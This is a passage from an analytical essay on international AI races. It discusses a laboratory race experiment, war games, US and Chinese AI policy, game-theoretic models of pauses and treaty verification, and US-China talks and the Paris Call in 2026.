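In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Players also earned points in every round. They got 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

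The winner could still lose all their points from the race in a setback. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback. Losers always kept what they had earned.

These rules strongly reward players for being slightly more reckless than their rivals. The table shows what players can expect in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent.

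| Rounds in which both choose Unsafe | Each player's expected points | Expected points for a player who chooses Unsafe once more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 48.8 | 78.7 |
| 4 | 37.8 | 57.2 |
| 6 | 26 | 34.9 |
| 7 | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| 8 | 13.4 | 11.8 |

One extra Unsafe choice adds 10 percentage points of risk but wins a player the whole prize instead of half. Each player therefore gains by choosing Unsafe once more than the other, until both choose it in eight rounds out of nine and each can expect about 13 points instead of 59. When the maximum risk is 10 percent, this competition does not leave both players worse off, because two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each, slightly more than two who always choose Safe.

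After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 percent and 90 percent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, in a plan they registered beforehand, that the 90 percent group would play more safely than the 60 percent group, but it did not. They added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first players behaved. This group appears more reckless than the others in a simple comparison, but the difference is not statistically significant in their regressions, which control for players' backgrounds. Those controls matter because 69 percent of the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

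Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, and those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe. A leader's general appetite for risk may therefore be a poor guide to how they would behave in a race, though a gamble worth at most £1.40 is a weak test of anyone's attitude to ruin.

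### Copying a rival and falling behind

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. In one analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. But two players may also choose alike because both are reacting to how the whole race has gone. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds by only about a third for a player who had just chosen Safe, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

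The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The next table, calculated from the fullest regression, shows how being one step further ahead changed a player's odds of choosing Unsafe.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 26% lower |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | 19% higher |
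| Both chose Unsafe | 23% higher |

Players who were behind were clearly more reckless only when both players had just chosen Safe, and that effect is statistically significant only when the regression includes each player's first choice. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they caution that the results are associations and do not prove that one round's choice caused the next.

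The researchers also simulated a population of players who tend to imitate whichever strategy earns more. Always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10 percent. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent it was tit for tat, which opens with Safe. The simulation came closest to the real players' behavior when imitation was very noisy. At that noise level, a player earning 50 points less than another would copy that player only 62 percent of the time, when chance alone would give 50 percent. The real players probably followed these strategies only loosely.

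A player who cared only about money would also have taken risks to catch up, because winning brought 100 points. The experiment therefore can't show that anyone cared about relative gains. To find out, researchers could pay players only for their own progress, show some of them how far ahead their rival was, and see whether those players took more risks than the others.

The danger in the game also differed from an AI catastrophe because it fell only on the winner, whereas losing an AI race would not protect a country from a catastrophe that the winner caused. If both players had chosen Unsafe in eight of nine rounds at a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who had chosen Safe in one more round would have lost the race but kept 15.6 points, more than the 13.4 expected from a tie.

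### War games

Role-playing games can include a shared disaster, and the players can be people who know how governments work. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. A game takes four to five hours and typically has four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported that races made the simulated world less stable, and that teams often made international agreements but had trouble keeping them.

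The evidence comes from the recollections of the people who ran the games, and they may remember a dramatic collapse better than a quiet success. The designers also decided how much a team could gain by rushing and how likely a disaster was, so the frequency of races partly reflects their view of AI. Finally, players may take more risks than real officials would, because a disaster in the game does not harm them.

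In RAND's exercises, participants advise the American president during an imaginary crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had reached what it considered AGI and asked the government for help.

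Participants who gave less weight to threats to humanity than to the threat of falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures.

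Neither disagreement requires anyone to value national standing for its own sake. Suppose two advisers both think there is a 25 percent chance that falling behind would lead to Chinese domination. In the earlier example, that chance justified accepting an added risk of catastrophe of up to 22.6 percent if the rival was also racing. If one adviser thinks racing would add a 5 percent risk and the other thinks it would add 30 percent, the first should recommend racing and the second should not, even if they care equally about everything at stake.

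But the advisers' beliefs may depend on what they want. Someone determined to beat China has a motive to consider AI safe, and someone who dislikes military competition has a motive to consider it dangerous. RAND could check this by asking participants to estimate the risk before they hear about the Chinese program and again afterwards. If their estimates fell because of the news, even though they had learned nothing new about the technology, rivalry would be affecting their judgment of the danger as well as their willingness to accept it.

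RAND could also run the same crisis with and without a rival. Girven counts 52 runs of RAND's exercises across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasted two hours, so the average run had about 13 players. That is enough people to compare two versions of a scenario, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of rivalry if China is close behind in every version.

### The United States since 2022

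Real governments seldom announce that they are accepting a risk of catastrophe to stay ahead. Evidence that a government wanted a lead does not show that it accepted such a risk. We would also need to find a safety measure that it dropped or weakened, and evidence that it did so because of a rival.

The wish for a lead is well documented. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan announced that the Biden administration had abandoned an older export control policy of trying to "stay only a couple of generations ahead" of competitors in certain key technologies. For the most important ones, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." His examples were advanced logic and memory chips, not AI models. *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (The Wire China, 2026) describes what became known as the Sullivan doctrine as having the more modest aim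 of staying several generations ahead in chips and AI.

Suppose a sale of chips to China would earn American companies $1 billion and reduce the American lead from five generations to four. Under the old policy, Washington could approve the sale, because a four-generation lead was more than enough. A government that wants the largest possible lead counts the smaller lead as a loss, as in Grieco's formula, where every increase in the gap matters as much as the last.

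Sullivan's reasons had more to do with security than pride. He said that restrictions on technology had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment, and that export controls could weaken an adversary's battlefield capabilities over time. Powell's model explains this kind of concern.

The same administration introduced safety measures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies developing the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) presented a later memorandum as a strategy for "harnessing the power and managing the risks of AI". On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he summarized the approach to China as "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition".

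So a government can want the largest possible lead and still add safety rules. But these rules were a weak test of its priorities, because reporting test results takes a company little time and the United States was ahead. A requirement to delay a model by six months while a Chinese competitor caught up would have shown more about what the administration was willing to sacrifice.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He said the United States was the leader in AI and the administration "plans to keep it that way", according to The Free Press. *'Deregulatory flavor'* (Stancy, 2025) reported that he also warned against working with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI.

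The revocation is the clearest case of an American government dropping a safety measure. A Republican president would probably have revoked the order even if China had no AI industry, although Vance's words make rivalry look like the reason. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The promise did not mention China, and it came six months before DeepSeek released the R1 model that alarmed many Americans about their lead.

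Vance's speech was also aimed largely at allies. Adamson and Madhani (2025) described it as a rebuke to European efforts to curb the risks of AI, and reported his warning that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. In *Read*, the Spectator's transcript, Vance complained that people discussing new technology are often "too self-conscious, too risk-averse". Someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated and the economic benefits are large would say this even without a rival. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) notes that Vance did allow that not all safety concerns "go out the window".

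The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, compared AI to the space race and treated some kinds of safety work as part of winning, and others as an obstacle. It recommended removing regulations that slow development and steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. But it also recommended that the government test advanced models for national security risks and fund research on how to understand and control AI systems.

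The US government let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China before it tightened the rules in November 2026. The sales increased the American company's revenue and gave Chinese developers more computing power. A government that simply wanted to be as far ahead as possible would not have approved them unless it thought they would keep China dependent on American suppliers. Lobbying by Nvidia is a simpler explanation, though both may be true.

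Rivalry may also reduce safety by preventing governments from making rules together, even if no government repeals anything. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's aggressive approach to China risks starting a conflict and undoing progress towards a global framework for AI safety. Yet the two governments have kept talking. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that AI was among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026.

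### China's words and rules

Chinese officials criticize the race more often than they promise to win it. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared developing AI to driving and said that nobody can accelerate confidently without working brakes. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, argued ahead of the Paris summit that worsening US-China relations were making it harder for the two countries to manage the risks together.

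These arguments may be sincere, but they also suit a country that is behind. If the leader and a follower seven months behind both pause for a year, the follower can use the time to study what the leader has already published. Officials in Beijing therefore have a reason to recommend caution to Washington whether or not they fear a catastrophe. China's own rules, especially those that slow Chinese companies, are better evidence of whether they do.

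In 2023, China weakened a regulation on generative AI before adopting it. The April draft would have required everything a model produced to be true and accurate. The final version, published in July, called for effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted research on systems that companies did not offer to the public. ChatGPT had appeared the previous November, so Chinese officials had reason to worry about falling behind. But the economy was also weak, companies had objected to the draft, and no developer could have met the original requirement. Much of the regulation concerned political content, so relaxing it is weak evidence of how much risk of catastrophe Beijing would accept.

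In October 2026, China proposed export controls on AI technology. Such controls show that Beijing, like Washington, sees some of its technology as an advantage worth protecting, but they are not evidence that it has given up safety to get that advantage. A country can keep a model from foreigners and still test it thoroughly at home, and restricting exports of a dangerous system may even make a catastrophe less likely.

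Brookings describes China as running several races at once, which suggests another reason for caution. If Beijing mainly wants factories and hospitals to use AI, it has less to gain from developing AGI first, and may reject the American idea of a race without being any more careful. It would be evidence of greater care if a Chinese regulator held back a leading company's model for safety reasons while an American competitor released a similar one.

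### How to tell the motives apart

A government may race because it wants to beat a rival, because it thinks the danger is low, or because it hopes for economic gain. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. Such officials would race even if they had no interest in beating anyone. Governments that race for different reasons should, however, react differently when their circumstances change.

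The earlier two-country game can show how. When both countries are careful, each has 100, and when both race and survive, each has 105. Consider four governments that are all racing against a racing rival:

- The unworried government cares only about its own gains and thinks that each racing country adds a 1 percent risk of catastrophe.
- The competitive government has a *k* of 1 and puts the added risk at 15 percent.
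- The fearful government has a *k* of zero and also puts the added risk at 15 percent, but thinks there is a 25 percent chance that falling behind would lead to domination.
- The ambitious government has a *k* of zero and agrees that the added risk is 15 percent, but expects racing to be worth 150 instead of 105 or 110.

| New development | Unworried | Competitive | Fearful | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
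| It learns that its rival has become careful | Races | Races | Is careful | Races |
| It can sign an agreement that reliably binds both countries | Refuses | Signs | Signs | Refuses |
| Strong evidence shows that each racing country adds a 15 percent risk | Is careful | Races | Races | Races |

Evidence about the danger changes only the unworried government's behavior, because the others already believe the danger is real. The unworried government refuses the agreement because it expects 102.9 if both countries race and 100 if both are careful. The competitive and fearful governments expect only about 76 if both race, so they would sign. Of these two, only the competitive government keeps racing once its rival is careful.

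These predictions assume that the government acts as a single decision-maker. If companies are shaping its policy, we should look for cases where their profits conflict with the national lead. A government that repeatedly sides with the companies in those cases, for example by approving sales that help a rival, is probably not racing mainly for national standing. We can learn little about motives from cases where companies cite China when asking for weaker safety rules, because weaker rules would serve both their profits and the supposed national interest.

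The American record fits the unworried and ambitious governments at least as well as the other two. Vance emphasized opportunity and complained about excessive caution, and the administration's party had planned to revoke Biden's order before the Chinese challenge became so visible. But this evidence comes largely from public statements, and a politician who privately feared both China and AI might still prefer to sound optimistic. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet had to decide whether to accept an agreement it could reliably verify, which would be the most informative test.

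### What the public prefers

Voters seem less willing than the Trump administration to give up safety for speed. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred developing it as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

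Respondents were not told who might get ahead if the United States slowed down. Someone who accepts a delay in launching a useful product might feel differently if China launched it first. The question also combined AI safety with data security, so some respondents may have been thinking of stolen passwords rather than a catastrophe.

In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe varied how they presented the rivalry. Some respondents read a nationalist message about AI, others read about the dangers of an arms race with China or an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read none of these. Respondents then rated how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. They separately rated how far they agreed that it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if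 it had to give up some of its advantages.

Only the people who had read about the dangers of an arms race agreed significantly more with cooperation than with investment. The others supported the two about equally. This suggests that many people hold both views, and that a short text can affect which one they support more. But the survey predates ChatGPT by more than four years, and respondents could agree with both statements, so they never had to say how much danger they would accept to stay ahead.

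A better survey would measure how much risk people would accept. Researchers could tell each respondent that racing carries a risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every country, vary that risk at random from 1 to 50 percent, and find the level at which half of respondents stop supporting the race. They could also vary what respondents are told would happen if the United States held back: nobody else would develop the technology for ten years, Canada would develop it safely first, or China would develop it safely first. Yeung and Quek's comparison of China with an unnamed country used a similar method.

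Suppose respondents accepted a 9 percent risk to avoid coming second to Canada and 24 percent to avoid coming second to China. The difference could come from fear of domination or from dislike of being overtaken by that particular country. Telling some respondents that China could not use its lead to threaten the United States would help separate these explanations. If they believed this and accepted only a 9 percent risk, fear would explain the difference. If they believed it and still accepted 24 percent, they would be accepting the extra risk for national standing.

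## Safety agreements between states that watch each other's gains

A government that would accept a 24 percent risk of catastrophe to avoid coming second to China doesn't have to take that risk if China slows down too. In the two-country game, the governments end up level whether both race or both take care, so even governments obsessed with their rivals prefer that both take care, unless racing adds very little risk.

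The steel treaty in the introduction was hard to sign because it put A further behind B every year. A limit that slows two AI programs equally leaves the gap between them unchanged and makes both countries safer. But the two countries may not start out even, one may cheat, and other countries may not join.

### A leader and a laggard

Suppose country A has 100 units of AI computing power and country B has 50. If both freeze at their current levels, A stays 50 ahead. If both cut by a fifth, A's lead falls to 40, although it still has twice as much as B. If both accept a ceiling of 60, A has to scrap 40 units, and B can build 10 more to match A. Each of these rules treats the countries alike in some way, but A will prefer the freeze and B the ceiling.

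Even a limit that keeps the gap constant can appeal to one side more than the other. Suppose country A would have 110 if it were careful and 115 if it raced and survived, while country B would have 90 or 95. The gap is 20 whether both are careful or both race. The table applies Grieco's formula to this example, assuming that each country that races adds a 5 percent risk that they don't survive.

| *k* | A if both are careful | A if both race | B if both are careful | B if both race |
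|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 103.8 | 90 | 85.7 |
| 1 | 130 | 121.8 | 70 | 67.7 |
| 3 | 170 | 157.9 | 30 | 31.6 |

The more A cares about the gap, the more it gains from the agreement, because it has a lead to protect from catastrophe. B refuses once its *k* passes about 2.2. Surviving in second place is then worth so little to B that it prefers the extra 5 points to the extra safety.

B has a stronger reason to refuse if racing might put it in front. If there is a 30 percent chance that the countries would swap places in a race, racing is worth 91.2 to B even when *k* is zero, slightly more than the 90 it gets from the agreement. When *k* is 1, racing is worth 83.9 and the agreement only 70. But A could persuade B to agree by giving it 5 points, perhaps as access to its best models. The agreement would then be worth 85 to B and 115 to A, compared with 83.9 and 105.6 from a race.

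Japan was once in B's position. In 1922 it signed a naval treaty that allowed it three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States were each allowed. In 1934, after failing to win parity, it announced that it would leave the treaty.

Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to reassure a country that is behind. The leader could share its best models, accept a cap on computing power, or let the laggard veto new training runs. Leaders would much prefer to promise only that they won't threaten anyone's sovereignty, for instance by not building missile defenses that undermine nuclear deterrence. A laggard has reason to find that promise inadequate, because the leader could later discover a way around deterrence that the promise didn't cover, and by then the laggard would be too far behind to bargain. It may therefore press for a share of the technology while it still has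 influence.

### When a moratorium serves both states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates when two states would each choose to pause the development of superintelligence. A state that races runs a 15 percent risk of losing control of its AI if it wins, while a state that pauses runs none. Four variables determine what they do:

- The winner's advantage, *W*, is how much worse a safe defeat is than a safe victory. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything.
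- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is how far a catastrophe falls below zero on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, is how much luck affects who wins.

If both states pause or both race, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/*σ*))

A mutual pause therefore leaves each state's chance of winning exactly where it was, and both are better off pausing together than racing together. Whether each would keep to the pause is another matter, because a state that races against a pausing rival improves its odds. It will hold back only if

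*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*))(1 − *P*) − 1

where *P* is now that state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival is racing, the state pauses only if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1

The table gives both thresholds when the winner takes everything and *σ* is 0.1. In the last two rows, the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

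| State | Cost of catastrophe at which it pauses if its rival pauses | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two level states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Laggard | 2.8 | 13.4 |

These costs are easier to interpret as the risks a state would accept. When the winner takes everything, a state would accept up to a 1/(1 + *C*) chance of catastrophe to turn a safe defeat into a victory. Two evenly matched states can therefore sustain a pause if neither would accept a risk above 39 percent, but a state pauses alone only if it would accept no more than 10 percent. A state that is behind keeps to a joint pause only if it would accept no more than 26 percent.

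Concern for standing, *k*, affects the result by changing the risk a state accepts, which is called enmity in the earlier race models. In the example there, raising *k* from zero to 1 raised enmity from 0.2 to 0.5. Two level states would therefore keep to a joint pause if *k* were zero for both, but not if it were 1.

A large lead can produce what *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both race or both pause, subversion occurs for any *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6. By racing alone, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The leader still pauses because it will probably win anyway and has more to lose by being reckless.

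The 15 percent figure is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers. If racing carried a 5 percent risk, with states giving up correspondingly less safety for speed, the threshold for two evenly matched states to keep a joint pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. At the original 15 percent risk, giving luck a larger role (*σ* = 0.2) lowers the threshold from 1.6 to 0.8, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins the race.

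Even if both states in this model pause, one still reaches superintelligence safely and wins, so the model compares a careful race with a reckless one. A ban that stopped anyone from winning might suit a laggard better, since it would no longer expect to lose. But states would also be more tempted to break a ban than a pause, because the cheater might have no competition.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing experts' warnings, opinion polls and official actions since 2023. Trump revoked one of those actions, Biden's executive order on AI safety, in 2025. Public concern may well be growing, but government policy has not moved steadily in one direction.

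### Catching a cheat

Two states may both want an agreement and still doubt that the other will keep it. Aarne and Petrie propose tamper-resistant chips that could prove compliance without revealing everything else about a laboratory's work. In their game-theoretic model, a state that breaks the agreement starts a race, and the key variable is how much of a head start it gets before its rival finds out.

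If winning is again worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is again 10 percent, a state cheats only if doing so gives it at least a 74 percent chance of winning. When two states are evenly matched, one that cheats and is caught immediately has about a 50 percent chance. If one that escapes detection has a 90 percent chance, inspectors need to catch only about 40 percent of violations to make cheating unprofitable.

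That result depends on treating defeat as worth nothing, the same as catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. The table shows what happens if defeat is worth 0.5 and if the states also care about the gap.

| Value of defeat to the loser before counting the gap | *k* | Chance of winning at which a state cheats | Share of cheats inspectors must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 74% | 40% |
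| 0.5 | 0 | 61% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 54% | 91% |

Agreements between states that watch each other's gains therefore need much better inspection, but not perfect inspection. If inspectors caught all cheating at once, a cheating state would be as likely to finish behind as ahead, so the possible lead and the possible deficit would cancel out. Cheating would then be worth 0.9, whatever the value of *k*, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement.

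How well inspection would work depends on what the cheat wants to do. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every thousand finished chips, chosen at random. If a country slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production to train a forbidden model, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of them. If it slipped in ten, the chance would be 1 percent, and a single compromised chip might be enough to steal a powerful model. A country could also claim that some of its chips had gone missing.

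Chips could instead be designed to block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie think this would probably be less stable than using chips that only report their activity, although it sounds safer. A state that found a way around the restrictions could race while its rival's chips were still restricted. With reporting alone, the rival can respond as soon as it learns of a violation. But both countries would also have large amounts of unrestricted computing power ready to use, and the agreement could collapse into a very fast race.

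In the same game, a leader might refuse to sign. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning without an agreement, and defeat is worth nothing, racing is worth 1.08 to it, slightly more than the 1 it gets by signing. It would sign if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 17 percent, or if the laggard offered concessions worth more than 0.08. The laggard could offer that much and still gain, since a race is worth only 0.27 to it. Which side has to make concessions depends on which expects to do better without a deal, and in the earlier example the leader had to make them.

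Good inspection also can't save an agreement that leaves one side better off attacking, the limit that Fearon called the war constraint.

### Countries outside the agreement

Snidal's finding that outsiders make cooperation more attractive doesn't apply when the partners agree to slow down, because other countries then gain on them. A third country 18 months behind could catch up during an 18-month pause by copying, but it would have to do its own research to pull ahead.

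The two leading countries may be able to prevent this by controlling the supply of chips. Aarne and Petrie note that no country makes the most advanced chips alone, so the leaders and their suppliers could sell only to countries that joined. Dasdan (2025) is much less hopeful, arguing in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI is harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, partly because entering the field is easier and verifying compliance is harder, and because the same technology brings both economic and military power.

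That argument is weaker for the largest systems, because they need data centers with hundreds of thousands of chips, which are hard to build unnoticed. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips a given capability requires, so a pause that could safely leave out small countries at first might have to include many of them later.

### Dividing a much larger prize

The technology theorist Eric Drexler argues that governments would have less reason to fight over AI's benefits if they understood how much AI could produce. He made this argument in a 2018 talk and a later essay, both called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. ("Pareto" refers to changes that benefit at least one party and harm none.) If AI made total resources a thousand times larger, even half would be an enormous gain. Getting 90 percent instead would add comparatively little, and trying to get it might start a war that destroyed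 everything.

Suppose two countries each have half of today's resources and value equal percentage increases equally, as in the logarithmic case in Jones's calculations. A country can settle for half of the larger future total or try to seize 90 percent of it. If the attempt fails, it keeps only what it has today. The table shows the highest chance of failure it would accept.

| Growth in total resources | Value of half | Value of 90 percent | Highest accepted chance of failure |
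|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | 20% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |

Raising the share from 50 to 90 percent adds 0.59 in every row. Drexler concedes in a footnote that a logarithmic formula therefore doesn't make the larger share less valuable, but argues that people care less about doubling a windfall than about doubling what they have now. Drexler could have conceded less, because even under the logarithmic formula, a country has more to lose by gambling as the fair share grows. With a risk aversion of 2, it would accept less than a 0.05 percent chance of failure when resources grow a thousandfold.

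The argument is weaker for a country that values its standing relative to its rival. In the logarithmic case, a country that took 90 percent of resources would be 2.2 ahead of its rival in utility. With a *k* of 1, it would accept a 29 percent chance of failure to take that share, even if resources grew a thousandfold. It would accept an 87 percent chance if resources grew by only half, so abundance still greatly reduces the risk such a country would accept.

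The prospect of shared wealth may not help if a country wants to be first. Suppose a government values being clearly first as much as all the wealth that AI could bring it. It would then accept nearly a 50 percent chance of losing the wealth in order to try for both, however rich an equal split would make it. Even if two countries both become a thousand times richer, they can't both dominate. Drexler acknowledges that the desire for status limits his argument and that the desire for power over others is a greater problem.

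His later essay, *Coercive Cooperation*, gives each country 95 if both seek security through defense. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other is subordinated and gets −100. If both do, neither can predict which of those two payoffs it will get. These payoffs do not guarantee cooperation, because 100 is more than 95. But a country that cared only about its own gains would do better to cooperate if a bid for domination had more than a 2.5 percent chance of ending in subordination. With a *k* of 1, that chance would have to be more than 34 percent. Drexler notes that the small difference between 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

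The figure of 95 is also based on the assumption that AI can make both countries secure, for example by designing defenses that protect one without threatening the other. Drexler thinks governments overlook this possibility, and proposes that whichever country recognizes it first should press the other to cooperate. He prefers warnings about the dangers of an arms race to threats, because the warnings are true whether or not anyone acts on them. A rival might still suspect that the country urging it to disarm wanted an advantage.

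### Talks and declarations in 2026

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the White House and China's State Council. By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

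Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on November 19, agreeing that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead.

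These measures are the easiest kind of balanced limit. An alert about a dangerous system can protect both countries without slowing either, and a rule about who orders an attack does not affect how fast anyone trains a model. But reporting an incident may reveal what a secret system can do, and it would be hard to verify that an officer had considered an AI's recommendation rather than just approved it.

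Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is unusually direct evidence of a president weighing safety against his country's lead. Guardrails that bound both countries equally would not necessarily reduce that lead, so Trump may have been thinking of rules for American companies alone, or expected China to cheat, or believed the United States would pull further ahead without limits. The remark does not show which, or how much danger he thought he was accepting.

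Washington has also kept trying to widen the gap, and tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA that the new restrictions would test the improvement in relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Other governments have promised more, though they have less of a lead to give up. On November 9, nine of them signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The signers promised to develop a common framework for testing advanced models and to share warnings of serious incidents. Developers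 promised that they would be able to shut down their models, including during training, and that they would support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Bessent took part in the discussions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak, and that it set no shared limits on risk. Without such limits, a company can keep its promises and still race its competitors. The Paris Call could nevertheless make a later agreement easier to verify, because governments that test models in the same way can compare the results.

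On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A framework that included every country would deal with the problem of outsiders, and China might accept independent inspectors more readily than American ones. But four days earlier in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If the United States holds to that position, a UN framework would slow only the countries that are already behind.
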